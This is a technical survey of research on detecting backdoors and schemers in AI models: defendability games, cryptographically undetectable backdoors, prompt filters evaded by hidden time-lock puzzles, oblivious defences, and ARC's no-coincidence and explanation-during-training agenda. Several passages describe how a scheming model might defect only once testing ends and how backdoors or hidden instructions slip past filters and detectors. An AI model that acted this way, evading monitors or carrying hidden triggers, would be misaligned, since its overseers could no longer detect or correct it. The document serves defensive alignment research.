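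A class is efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time defender can reach any confidence short of certainty, as long as $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the learner to make the predictions. This result needs no unproven assumption either.

The converse fails because some classes of functions can be defended but not efficiently learned, though the proof uses an idealised setting in which every program can consult a shared random function. One such class has $2^n$ functions whose outputs come from this shared function. No efficient program can learn them, because seeing some outputs doesn't help predict the others. But any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid $f^*$ to choose, and the defender wins by always accepting.

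The defender wins here without detecting anything, which is a little disappointing. The paper fixes this by letting each function override its output on one special input. The attacker can then always find a valid backdoor, but the defender can detect it by reading the function's description and checking whether the given input is the special one. Christiano and his co-authors conjecture that one-way functions suffice for a similar example without the shared random source. They had no natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. They call finding one a central challenge and suggest circuits of logarithmic depth as a candidate.

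### Circuits that can hide a trigger

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist, no polynomial-time defender can beat guessing by more than a negligible margin when the functions are circuits of any polynomial size. This holds even when all inputs are equally likely and the backdoored function $f^*$ differs from the original $f$ on just one of the $2^n$ inputs.

The proof uses a puncturable pseudorandom function. Its outputs look random to anyone without the secret key $K$. The owner can also make a "punctured" key, which works on every input except one, and whose holder still sees the missing output as random. The proof compares three obfuscated programs:

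| Program | What it contains | Output at $x^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| $f$ | The full key | Correct |
| $\tilde{f}$ | The key punctured at $x^*$, and a stored bit for $x^*$ | Correct |
| $f^*$ | The key punctured at $x^*$, and the opposite stored bit | Wrong |

The original $f$ and the intermediate $\tilde{f}$ compute the same function, so iO makes them indistinguishable. $\tilde{f}$ and $f^*$ differ only in the stored bit, which looks random to anyone with only the punctured key. So no efficient defender can tell $f$ from $f^*$, even when given $x^*$.

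The difficulty is entirely computational. The class of circuits that can be described in polynomially many bits has at most polynomial VC dimension, so a defender with unlimited time would win almost every game. A defender who had the full key would also win easily, by computing the correct output at $x^*$ and comparing it with the program's output. The theorem therefore rules out a general method that is given only the finished program, but leaves open whether extra information about how the program was made would help.

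This is the closest complexity theory has come to refuting MAD in the worst case. It means that a worst-case detector needs either a restriction on the models it will face or help beyond their weights. It doesn't refute MAD, because the game is only a stand-in for it.

### Catching a backdoor by its depth

Decision trees are a simpler class of functions, and a defender can detect triggers for them if all inputs are equally likely. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time, branches on its value, and continues until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. The defender runs the tree once on the input, counts how many different bits it reads, and rejects the input if the number is too large.

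Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, the defender wants 99% confidence, and $\varepsilon$ is below one in ten billion. The defender should then reject any input whose path tests 17 or more different bits. This causes few false alarms, because a random input reaches any given leaf that deep with probability at most $2^{-17}$, or one in 131,072. Even 1,000 such leaves would account for less than 1% of inputs.

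To see why the rule catches triggers, run both trees on $x^*$. Say that $f$ tests $k$ bits and $f^*$ tests $k^*$. Every input that matches $x^*$ on all these bits reaches the same two leaves, so $f$ and $f^*$ disagree on it as well. Such inputs make up at least $2^{-(k+k^*)}$ of the total, and a valid backdoor can't change more than $\varepsilon$, which gives

$$2^{-(k+k^*)} \le \varepsilon.$$

With these numbers, $k + k^*$ must be at least 34. The attacker chose $f$ before $x^*$ was drawn at random, so $k$ is at most 16 in over 99% of games. In those games, $k^*$ is at least 18, so the defender rejects.

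The depth rule is much faster than learning the tree, and it needs no examples. No one knows whether any efficient program can learn polynomial-size decision trees from uniformly random examples. Efficient programs can do it if they can choose their own inputs, but they have to evaluate the tree many times.

Of the defences in these theorems, this rule is also the closest to MAD. It looks only at how the tree arrived at this output, not at what the function does on other inputs. The paper calls such a defence mechanistic and suggests that similar ones exist for other piecewise constant functions.

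But a mechanistic defence can fail even on quite simple functions. One could try to protect logical formulas by checking whether any gate receives an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this. With four input bits, and writing "and" as multiplication, let $f = x_4x_3$ and

$$f^* = \big((x_1 \lor x_4x_2)\,x_2 \lor x_4x_3\big)\,x_3.$$

Multiplying out gives $f^* = x_1x_2x_3 \lor x_4x_3$, which differs from $f$ only on the input 1, 1, 1, 0. In longer formulas of this pattern, the multiplied-out version contains a part that almost never equals 1 on random inputs, so the trigger stands out. In the original form, every gate receives every combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time, however long the formula is, so the backdoor works through steps that are each ordinary on their own. A defender could perhaps rewrite the formula before checking it, but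 nobody has shown how to do this in general.

### How far the analogy with a schemer holds

In the analogy, $\mathcal{D}$ is the training distribution, $f$ is a model that cooperates everywhere, and $f^*$ is a schemer that cooperates in training. With unlimited computing time, the defender can win exactly when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$. This seems encouraging, because it is reasonable to assume that $\varepsilon$ is that small. The Alignment Research Center points out that if $\varepsilon$ were large compared with $1/d$, the schemer would misbehave often enough during training for training to correct it, provided that the amount of training data grows in line with the number of parameters.

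However, ARC doubts that the winning strategy would work on a schemer. The strategy trains new models on the suspect model's outputs. These models are unlikely to copy the misbehaviour if its trigger is random, because the trigger is unlikely to turn up in their training data. But a schemer's trigger isn't random, and if ordinary training produced one schemer, it might produce another each time the defender trains a new model. If so, the new models' majority vote would approve the defection. Other ways of favouring "normal" functions have a similar weakness. Many of them may favour scheming, because a model that reasons about consequences could be simpler or more general than one that doesn't.

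Another weak point is that the game lets the defender design a method for a known class $\mathcal{F}$, which the attacker can't leave. The depth rule is useless against an attacker who can use something other than a small decision tree. For a neural network, $\mathcal{F}$ could contain everything the architecture can compute. But neural networks are about as expressive as circuits, so the theorem about obfuscation applies to a class that large. To avoid that theorem, a defender would have to know that trained networks belong to a narrower class, and nobody has described one that both contains them and is easy to defend.

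Training is unlikely to produce anything as exact as an obfuscated, punctured pseudorandom function. ARC thinks it much more plausible that a network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers already find trained networks very hard to understand. A developer might overcome this by recording how the network formed during training, which corresponds to giving the defender the key. ARC also suggests changing the rules of the game. For example, the attacker could choose any trigger that meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check, or the defender could see every step of the attacker's computation. None of the theorems above settles these versions of the game.

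Whether a defender can detect triggers also depends on how the backdoor got into the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can only choose the labels of some training examples. If training on those labels installs a rule for recognising triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same procedure. A rule that is too hard to learn can't get into the model this way. This argument doesn't apply to the undetectable backdoors, because their makers tamper with the weights or the random numbers, or choose the function directly.

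Kaneko's theorem doesn't clearly favour the defender against a schemer, even though nobody writes a schemer's weights by hand. The defender needs representative, labelled examples of triggers, and a schemer that has never defected hasn't supplied any. The schemer's trigger also needn't come from the training labels, which could all be honest. Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the defender can reconstruct the rule, which is a different task from noticing that a backdoor exists.

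### Filters that can't see inside

Many developers put a fast filter in front of a slower model instead of examining the model itself. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch et al., 2025) proves that this can't work in general. In the paper, the filter checks each prompt before it reaches an untrusted model. The filter's designers can query the model while building the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's weights and must run much faster than the model.

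For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, Ball and colleagues construct a model and a source of malicious prompts that no such filter can distinguish from the innocent ones. They assume that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to make but take a long time to solve, however many processors one uses. A language model makes random choices when it generates text, and an attacker can hide a puzzle in those choices so that the resulting prompt still looks ordinary. The constructed model recovers the puzzle from the prompt, solves it, and follows the harmful instruction inside, but the filter doesn't have enough time to solve it.

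If the model and the malicious user share a secret key, one-way functions are enough to hide an instruction from every polynomial-time filter, including filters slower than the model. With public-key encryption, the user needs only a public key, which the filter can also have. Letting the filter rewrite prompts doesn't necessarily help, because an attacker could hide the instruction in a watermark that survives the rewriting, if a suitable watermarking scheme exists.

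Ball and colleagues also prove a result about filters that check a model's answers. Given any model, they can construct another that takes about as long to run and gives harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's. This holds even if the filter has more time than the model. But they also choose what counts as harmful as part of the proof, and neither the filter nor the model has access to that standard. The result shows that no efficient filter can catch every conceivable kind of harm, but it doesn't show that the harms people care about can be hidden this way.

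They acknowledge that their models are contrived, but point out that attackers have exploited weaknesses that once looked artificial, such as the flaw in Ethereum contracts that cost over 60 million dollars in 2016. They conclude that safety can't come from filters outside a model or, in their words, that an AI's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment.

These results support MAD more than they undermine it. A MAD detector reads the model's weights and internal activity, and ARC allows it about as much computation as the model uses. It could therefore detect the model's computation as it solves the puzzle, or find a secret key in the weights. This wouldn't help if the model were obfuscated, but the obstacle would then be the theorem about circuits, which applies even when the defender can see everything.

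### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to detect anything. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) discusses methods that clean a model's answers whether or not it has a backdoor, and compares them to washing your hands without knowing whether there are germs on them.

A simple method of this kind is smoothing, which runs the model on many slightly altered copies of an input and takes the most common answer. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (2022) proved that this works if the alterations are larger than the change that activates the backdoor and the true answers vary smoothly. But an attacker who knows the size of the alterations can design a backdoor that takes a larger change to activate. An attacker interested in one particular input can also corrupt the model's answers on all nearby inputs, with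 little effect on the model's overall accuracy.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid this by asking the model about inputs far from the suspicious one. Their idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 10 but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute $3 + 4$ safely, pick a random number, say 8, and ask the program for three results:

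$$3 + 8 \equiv 1, \qquad 4 - 8 \equiv 6, \qquad 1 + 6 \equiv 7 \pmod{10}.$$

The program has about a 15% chance of answering each question wrong, so the final result is wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even though the person never finds out which sums the program gets wrong. The modulus has to be much larger than 10 for the guarantee to be strong.

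Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend this to models whose correct answers are close to a linear function of $n$ numbers. To check an input $x^*$, the defender picks two other points on a straight line through it, so that each point on its own is equally likely to be anywhere in the domain. The model is accurate on average, so its answers at both points are probably good. The defender extends the line through these answers to $x^*$, repeats the procedure with other points, and takes the median. This can magnify small errors by a factor of about $n$, but the number of queries to the model doesn't depend on $n$, and the defender needs no labelled data. Learning the function from scratch would take a number of examples at least proportional to $n$. They prove similar results for polynomials and for certain functions of bits, including shallow decision trees.

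Their assumptions are almost the reverse of those in the defendability game:

| | Defendability game | Removal without detection |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the suspicious input? | Chance | The attacker |
| Who picks the distribution and the correct function? | The attacker | Nature |
| What does the defender see of the model? | Its full description | Only its outputs |
| Does the defender get correctly labelled examples? | No | In some versions |
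| What must the defender produce? | A verdict on the input | An answer that the attacker couldn't have influenced much |

Defence can therefore be possible even without a random trigger. The attacker may aim at any input in the domain if the correct answers have enough structure for the defender to work out one of them from many others. The defender can check that the model is accurate on average with a modest number of labelled examples, but usually has to assume that the correct answers have this structure. No method of this kind works for every distribution.

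This makes the approach hard to apply to the vault. Nobody knows a formula for computing the diamond's true state under one plan from its true states under several random plans, and a schemer's trigger may lie outside the domain where the model has proved accurate. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any useful structure of this sort.

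## Does every surprising behaviour have a short explanation that can be checked?

A detector that must work on any model needs help beyond the model's weights, and an explanation of the model's behaviour could provide it, if one exists. ARC expects explanations to exist mainly because of a principle about mathematics as a whole that comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers.

Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, notes that mathematicians are almost certain that each digit of $\pi$ turns up a tenth of the time in the long run, each pair of digits a hundredth of the time, and so on. Yet nobody has even ruled out that the digits are eventually all 0s and 1s. Gowers argues that a bias would need a reason, and that almost any reason he can imagine would have visible effects within the first million digits. His argument relies on what he calls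 the no-coincidence principle, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason.

For example,

$$e^{\pi\sqrt{163}} = 262537412640768743.99999999999925\ldots$$

is within a trillionth of a whole number, which would be an astonishing fluke for a number built from $e$, $\pi$ and a square root. But number theorists can write it as $640320^3 + 744$ plus terms that are all tiny.

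ARC accepts a heuristic argument as the reason and doesn't require a proof. Gowers applies the principle only to sufficiently natural statements. ARC can't accept this limit, because a claim about how a particular network with a trillion weights behaves isn't natural in his sense.

### The conjecture

ARC wanted a version precise enough to be true or false. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, published in February 2025, states one for reversible circuits. Every gate in such a circuit sends different inputs to different outputs, so the circuit as a whole only shuffles the possible strings of bits. Let $C$ be a reversible circuit with $3n$ input bits and $3n$ output bits. It has the property $P$ if no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros. ARC conjectures that there is a polynomial-time verifier $V$, which receives $C$ and an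 advice string $\pi$ (no longer the number), such that:

1. For every $C$ with property $P$, there is some $\pi$, of length polynomial in the size of $C$, for which $V(C,\pi) = 1$.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, there is no such $\pi$.

Take $n = 10$. The circuit shuffles about a billion strings of 30 bits, and $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ of them end in ten zeros. If the shuffle were random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should do so. The probability that none does is

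$$(1 - 2^{-10})^{2^{20}} \approx e^{-1024} \approx 10^{-445}.$$

For general $n$ it is about $e^{-2^n}$.

For large $n$, we shouldn't expect even one circuit to have $P$ by luck, despite the number of possible circuits. ARC suggests circuits with $n^2$ layers of $n$ gates, where each gate is one of the 40,320 reversible functions on three bits. At $n = 10$, that makes 1,000 gates, which one can choose in about $10^{4605}$ ways, so a huge number of these circuits should have $P$ by luck. But at $n = 20$, the probability that a given circuit has $P$ by luck is about $10^{-455{,}000}$, and there are fewer than $10^{70{,}000}$ such circuits. Some large circuits do have $P$, such as the one that flips every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones. ARC claims that every large circuit with $P$ has some structure of this kind, though usually less obvious, and that a short piece of advice can point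 it out.

ARC uses this way of counting in place of naturalness. Hilton explains that ten bits can pick out one of 1,024 possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by chance, without any further reason. A statement needs a further reason only if it is too improbable to be explained by the number of statements of its length.

ARC first tried a simpler property, that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. This failed because many natural kinds of random circuit nearly always compute a constant function, so the property isn't surprising. A verifier could also do well without advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs. Random reversible circuits behave much more like random functions, and sampling is unlikely to find a violation of $P$ when $n$ is large. ARC would revise the conjecture's exact wording if someone found a trick that made the conjecture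 trivial.

### Why ARC doesn't need NP = coNP

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a short proof that a program can check quickly, and coNP is the class for which a "no" has such a proof. A single bad input proves that a circuit lacks $P$, but proving that it has $P$ requires showing that none of the $2^{2n}$ relevant inputs is bad.

Deciding whether a circuit has $P$ is as hard as any problem in coNP. Given any circuit $D$ with $n$ input bits and one output bit, we can build a reversible circuit that splits its input into three $n$-bit blocks $x$, $y$ and $z$. It flips every bit of $z$ if $D(x) = 0$ and otherwise changes nothing. This circuit has $P$ exactly when $D$ never outputs 1, and deciding that is a standard example of the hardest problems in coNP.

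If NP and coNP were the same class, every circuit with $P$ would have a short proof that it has $P$. A verifier that accepted only valid proofs would then satisfy both of ARC's conditions, because $P$ is so rare among random circuits. But ARC and most complexity theorists believe that NP ≠ coNP.

ARC's conjecture is weaker because it lets the verifier make mistakes. The verifier only has to detect structure that might give a circuit $P$, not decide whether the circuit has $P$. For example, it could accept any circuit whose mix of gates is very different from a random circuit's.

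A harder case is a circuit that leaves the first $n$ bits alone and thoroughly scrambles the other $2n$. With $n = 10$, only 1,024 inputs to the scrambled part end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so there is a roughly 37% chance that none does. There may be no further reason why some of these circuits have $P$ and others don't. The verifier would then have to accept them all, and it would be wrong about most of them. These errors are allowed because almost no random circuit has this form.

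The conjecture will be very hard to refute. It follows from NP = coNP, so a refutation would prove that NP ≠ coNP and therefore that P ≠ NP, which would settle a famous open problem. The conjecture may also be impossible to prove. ARC suspects that, if true, it is independent of the standard axioms of set theory, because it seems impossible to rule out that some circuit has $P$ by sheer luck. ARC still thinks someone could find a specific verifier that probably works.

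### Counting triangles

A comment under *A computational no-coincidence principle* describes how ARC tested the idea on graphs before settling on circuits. Each graph has three groups of $n$ points, and any two points from different groups are connected with probability about $1/\sqrt{n}$. A triangle is a set of three connected points, one from each group. With $n = 10{,}000$, there should be about a million triangles, with a standard deviation of about 2,000, so a graph with ten million would be an outrageous coincidence.

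Here the no-coincidence principle is a theorem. The verifier must run in time proportional to the number of connections, so it can read the graph but can't count all its triangles directly. Short advice is still enough. In a random graph, each point belongs to about 100 triangles. If there are ten million triangles, some point in the first group of 10,000 must belong to at least 1,000 of them. The advice can name that point, and the verifier then goes through the list of connections once and counts how many complete a triangle with it.

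Two other researchers extended the result to polygons with more sides and to permanents, which resemble determinants without the minus signs. ARC concluded that these settings were too simple to be informative and moved on to circuits. In a graph with far more triangles than expected, the excess can always be shown by checking some single point, but nobody knows of a comparable shortcut for circuits.

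### Reducing the verifier's mistakes

The figure of 99% is somewhat arbitrary. Eric Neyman, who wrote ARC's post, calls it a lazy way to avoid specifying how the verifier's error rate should depend on its running time and the length of the advice. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption, the 1% of mistakes can be made as small as one likes. The argument concerns circuits without $P$:

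1. Let $L$ be the set of circuits that lack $P$ but that $V$ accepts anyway, given some advice.
2. Membership of $L$ has a short proof, consisting of a bad input and the advice that fools $V$. So the question of whether $C$ is in $L$ belongs to NP.
3. Whether a circuit lacks $P$ is among the hardest questions in NP. There is therefore an efficient translation that turns any circuit $C$ into another circuit $f(C)$, which lacks $P$ exactly when $C$ is in $L$.
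4. The new verifier accepts $C$ only if $V$ accepts both $C$ and $f(C)$, each with its own advice.

A circuit $C$ with $P$ still passes, because it isn't in $L$, so $f(C)$ also has $P$ and $V$ accepts $f(C)$ too. A circuit in $L$ passes only if $V$ also wrongly accepts its translation. If $V$ rejects half of these translations, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, and after ten such rounds to about 0.001%.

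The extra assumption is that $V$ always catches at least some fixed fraction of the translations. The assumption could fail, because the translation might turn every circuit in $L$ into another one that fools $V$. The argument's author finds it quite reasonable, but ARC's researchers didn't see why it should hold. Another drawback is that the bounds on the amplified verifier's running time and advice length may grow exponentially as the permitted error rate shrinks.

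The author leans towards thinking the conjecture is false. The result gives that view some support, because anyone who accepts both the conjecture and the extra assumption must also accept that there are verifiers that are almost never wrong. But one of ARC's researchers found the amplified version plausible too, and said that even an unconditional proof of the amplification wouldn't much reduce their confidence in the conjecture.

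### Reasons to doubt it

Neyman has discussed the conjecture with several professors of theoretical computer science and says that many people in the field think it is false. The most common worry is that it has to hold for every circuit with $P$, including circuits that nobody would ever build or train.

One commenter argued that most mathematical truths are arbitrary. If someone picks a complicated program and it runs for 15,000 steps without stopping, there may be no explanation shorter than the run itself. The commenter said mathematicians rarely notice such facts because they study the small minority of questions they find beautiful or interesting. If so, experience with famous theorems is weak evidence about arbitrary circuits. ARC replies that such facts aren't outrageous coincidences, because there are so many programs that some are bound to behave this way. This answers the example,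 but doesn't show that circuits with $P$ are any different.

The same commenter appealed to Gödel's work on formal systems, in which some true statements have only astronomically long proofs. The commenter expects that in any system of heuristic arguments, some true statements will similarly lack short arguments. ARC replied that its verifier doesn't have to read the advice as a proof in any system. That is true of the formal conjecture, but ARC ultimately wants advice written in some formal language of explanations, which might have the same problem.

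Other sceptics suspect that the principle holds for roughly compressible systems, for uninteresting reasons, but not in general. A trained network may well be compressible in this sense. The part of the conjecture that ARC needs could then be true even if the general conjecture is false, but ARC would lose its main argument for believing that part.

David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, finds the principle dubious even within mathematics. His most worrying example is the Hadamard conjecture, which concerns square grids of plus and minus signs in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places, such as

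$$\begin{pmatrix}+&+&+&+\\+&-&+&-\\+&+&-&-\\+&-&-&+\end{pmatrix}.$$

According to the conjecture, such a grid exists for every size that is a multiple of 4. A simple estimate that treats the pairs of rows as independent suggests otherwise, since it puts the expected number of grids with 16 rows at about two in a hundred million. Yet grids of that size do exist, because one can build them by repeatedly doubling a smaller grid. Methods like this cover many sizes, but nobody at ARC could find a simple reason why every multiple of 4 should work. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe the conjecture anyway. Matolcsi concludes that ARC is more or less committed to saying that either the conjecture is false or a simple reason for it remains undiscovered, which he calls an awkward position for the foundation of a research programme. This doesn't refute ARC's view, since someone may still find a simple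 reason.

ARC also has a little experimental evidence for the conjecture. Its researchers generated small random circuits with property $P$ and found that the structure responsible for it was immediately obvious in each. They acknowledge that this does not settle the question for large circuits, where the conjecture could fail.

### From circuits to neural networks

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, take a step towards a version of the conjecture for neural networks. They first needed random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, because otherwise a property that looks rare could simply result from a network treating all inputs alike.

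Whether this happens depends on the activation function $\sigma$, the simple function that each neuron applies to its input. In a very wide network with suitably scaled random weights, two inputs that are uncorrelated at one layer have correlation

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)]^2}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]}$$

at the next, where $z$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. This is zero only if $\sigma$ averages to zero. The popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0, doesn't. Two inputs with a correlation of 0.5 reach 0.61, 0.68 and 0.74 over the next three layers, and eventually the network hardly distinguishes them. If we subtract about 0.4 from ReLU so that it averages to zero, the correlation falls instead, to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that it shrinks exponentially with depth for every nonlinear activation function with mean zero, and for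 no others. The proof relies on an approximation that ignores some effects of finite width.

They then state a conjecture for random networks that use the tanh function, which has mean zero. The network takes $n$ numbers and returns $n$ numbers, and the property meant to be rare is that none of the $2^n$ inputs made up of 1s and −1s gives an output whose entries are all negative. As printed, this property doesn't seem to be rare. Each input has a $2^{-n}$ chance of giving such an output, so on average one input per network does, and if the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks have no such input. No verifier could accept all of these networks and reject 99% of random networks. A small change would fix this, such as considering only whether the first half of the output's entries are all negative.

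Dunbar and Aaronson are agnostic about whether their conjecture is true. They note that their networks produce less perfect randomness than reversible circuits, whose outputs depend on each other only to an exponentially small degree. A neural network might need exponential width to match this. They think that if the original conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits can be common and we should expect to find them inside AI models. That seems too strong, because a single contrived family of circuits without short explanations would refute the original conjecture, and training might never produce anything like it.

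As of October 2026, nobody appears to have proved or refuted either conjecture. ARC had already stopped working directly on its own version when it published the conjecture, and now concentrates on a related idea, the matching sampling principle. *Low probability estimation* describes this as the idea that an algorithm that uses the system's structure should be able to estimate any quantity at least as well as random sampling can. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) supports this for typical wide, untrained networks, but that isn't evidence that every circuit with an outrageous property has an explanation.

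### Advice that exists but can't be found

Even if ARC's conjecture is true, it may not provide the kind of explanation that MAD needs. A detector has to divide an explanation into mechanisms and check which of them apply to a new case. The conjecture only requires a verifier that accepts or rejects a whole circuit, and the advice the verifier uses needn't describe the circuit's structure. ARC acknowledges that its formal statement is weaker in this respect than what it believes.

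Finding the advice is a more serious problem. The verifier can check any proposed string quickly, but there are more 300-bit strings than atoms in the observable universe. Suppose someone designs a circuit whose structure guarantees $P$ and then obfuscates it. Short advice exists, since it can consist of the original circuit, the reason that circuit has $P$, and the random choices used in the obfuscation. The verifier can repeat the obfuscation and compare the results. But someone who has only the obfuscated circuit may have no efficient way to recover any of this.

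This is why ARC plans to collect advice during training. According to a reply from ARC's side to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, the hope is that for a network with a trillion parameters, ARC can learn a single explanation of about the same size and use it to answer typical questions about the network. A very specific question might need extra advice, about as long as the question itself. The conjecture doesn't address whether training can produce such an explanation, because it concerns only the finished circuit and not the process that led to it.

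## Can explanations be built during training, before anything is hidden?

Anyone who obfuscates a circuit starts with the readable version, so an observer who was present could keep a copy. ARC hopes that a neural network's structure can be captured in a similar way during training. In the worst case, nobody can recover that structure from the finished weights, but training builds it through many small adjustments. A developer could record each piece as it appears and later give the record, as advice, to a program that estimates how the network will behave.

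When ARC wrote *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, it considered finding explanations the likely main technical risk in its plan. By contrast, it expected significant progress within six months on defining "explanation" and on checking whether an explanation covers a particular case. ARC still saw a plausible argument that the search is feasible, because it becomes a well-posed problem once someone defines what to look for.

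*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the 2026 overview from the Alignment Research Center, describes the current plan as a pipeline:

1. Monitor training to detect structure as it enters the weights.
2. Turn that structure into advice.
3. Give the advice to a mechanistic estimator, which estimates the model's average behaviour from its weights.
4. Use the estimator, together with a description of the inputs the model will face, to estimate the probability of catastrophe.
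5. Train the model to make that estimate smaller.

ARC calls the fourth step low probability estimation. It doesn't require anyone to have seen the model cause a catastrophe even once.

The advice has to cover everything the model has learned, however obscure. In the builder-breaker game, one AI corrupted a camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human knew. If monitoring had recorded that fact when the model learned it during training, the estimator could use it too, and would assign a higher probability of catastrophe to a plan that relied on it. The overview argues that extracting all such facts from a finished model is infeasible for cryptographic reasons, but that extracting them during training is probably possible. It calls it "very loosely correct" to describe this as training a second model that is known to be honest.

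### Never assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. For example, if a model has low error on 100 random inputs, an estimator may not assume that its average error is low. The rule also covers the model's parts, so if two neurons rise and fall together on 100 samples, the estimator may not assume that they do so in general.

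The overview illustrates this with prime factors. Let $\lambda(i)$ be $+1$ if $i$ has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and $-1$ if it has an odd number. For example, $12 = 2 \cdot 2 \cdot 3$ has three, so $\lambda(12) = -1$. The task is to estimate the average of $\lambda$ over the numbers up to $2^{30}$, about a billion.

Suppose we factor 1,000 random numbers and find that 530 have an even number of prime factors and 470 an odd number, so the values of $\lambda$ add up to 60. There are two ways to continue:

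$$\text{sampling: } \frac{60}{1000} = 0.06, \qquad \text{mechanistic: } \frac{60}{2^{30}} \approx 0.00000006.$$

Sampling relies on the 1,000 numbers being representative. The mechanistic estimate is based on the presumption that even and odd are equally common and that one number's value tells us nothing about another's. It therefore starts at zero, and checking a number changes only that number's tiny contribution to the average. If the presumption is right, the true average is probably within a few hundred-thousandths of zero, so the mechanistic estimate is far more accurate than the sampling estimate.

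If the presumption of independence is wrong, the mechanistic estimate could be very inaccurate, while sampling would still work. ARC answers that a failure of independence would have a reason, which someone could give to the estimator as advice. This again relies on the no-coincidence principle, without which there is no general reason to expect a mechanistic estimator to be accurate. The rule does allow an estimator to choose at random which cases to examine, as long as it draws no conclusions about the others.

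This strictness matters for a schemer because good answers in testing are weak evidence of what the model will do once it detects that testing is over. The overview also describes mechanistic analysis as breaking a frightening object into pieces that can't conspire. A schemer consists entirely of neurons, none of which can scheme alone, so inspecting them one at a time would find nothing wrong. The pieces have to be simple, and a careful observer with limited computing time must be unable to find any relation between them.

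### The Matching Sampling Principle

In 2025 ARC adopted a standard for judging such estimators. The Alignment Research Center states it in *Competing with sampling* as the Matching Sampling Principle. Let $M_\theta(c,x)$ be the output of a network with parameters $\theta$, where $c$ is a context and $x$ is an input. The principle says that every architecture has an estimator $G$, and every $\theta$ has an explanation $\pi$ at most a constant factor longer than $\theta$, such that for every $\varepsilon > 0$:

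1. $G$ takes about as long as running the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times.
2. On average over random contexts, its squared error is no larger than that of $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples:
$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$
3. $G$ is mechanistic.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the estimator competes with 10,000 samples. The contexts prevent $\pi$ from simply stating the answer, because a short explanation can include one average but not a separate average for every context.

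ARC's case for the principle rests on examples like a circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, although a simple estimate gives 50%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. ARC argues that so large a gap can't be an accident across all $2^{100}$ inputs, so some structure must be responsible. Perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and 502 of their 1,024 combinations give 1. The explanation then only needs to specify that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, and the estimator can run the circuit on all 1,024 combinations. If it has time for only half of them, it can assume the rest average 50% and still do slightly better than sampling.

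The principle is a conjecture, and one of its three conditions contains an undefined word. Even if true, it guarantees only that an explanation exists. A second version, which ARC calls "train and explain", is about finding one. A training algorithm $T$ turns a string of random bits $s$ into the parameters $\theta = T(s)$. For each $T$ there should be an explaining algorithm $E$ that receives the same random bits and produces an explanation $\pi = E(s)$ in at most a constant multiple of $T$'s running time. $E$ can therefore retrace every step of $T$. If explaining takes as much compute as training, the total doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

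This is how ARC hopes to get around obfuscation. If training scrambled a network, $E$ would have access to both the original and the scrambling. But the conjecture doesn't provide a way to find $E$ for a given $T$, so someone would still have to design an explaining algorithm for the training that AI companies use.

The estimator also doesn't have to verify the advice, unlike the verifier in ARC's no-coincidence conjecture. Suppose training tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusual by chance. An observer of the search can report this, but may have no short proof of it. ARC thinks the estimator should trust the report. That is reasonable when the developer runs the explaining algorithm, but it doesn't protect a customer like the bank that bought a model for its loan decisions, if both the model and the advice come from a company the customer doesn't trust.

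Nobody knows what the advice should look like. The overview's example is AlphaZero, which learned board games only by playing against itself. A short program with the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed determines every weight in the network, but running that program means repeating the training. ARC currently guesses that the advice should be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

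*Competing with sampling* suggests a related approach. Researchers would find an estimator that works for any network that can't be rebuilt quickly from a much shorter description. For all other networks, the estimator would receive the shorter description as advice and work on that instead. It is unclear whether an explaining algorithm could find the description in time.

### What ARC has shown for random networks

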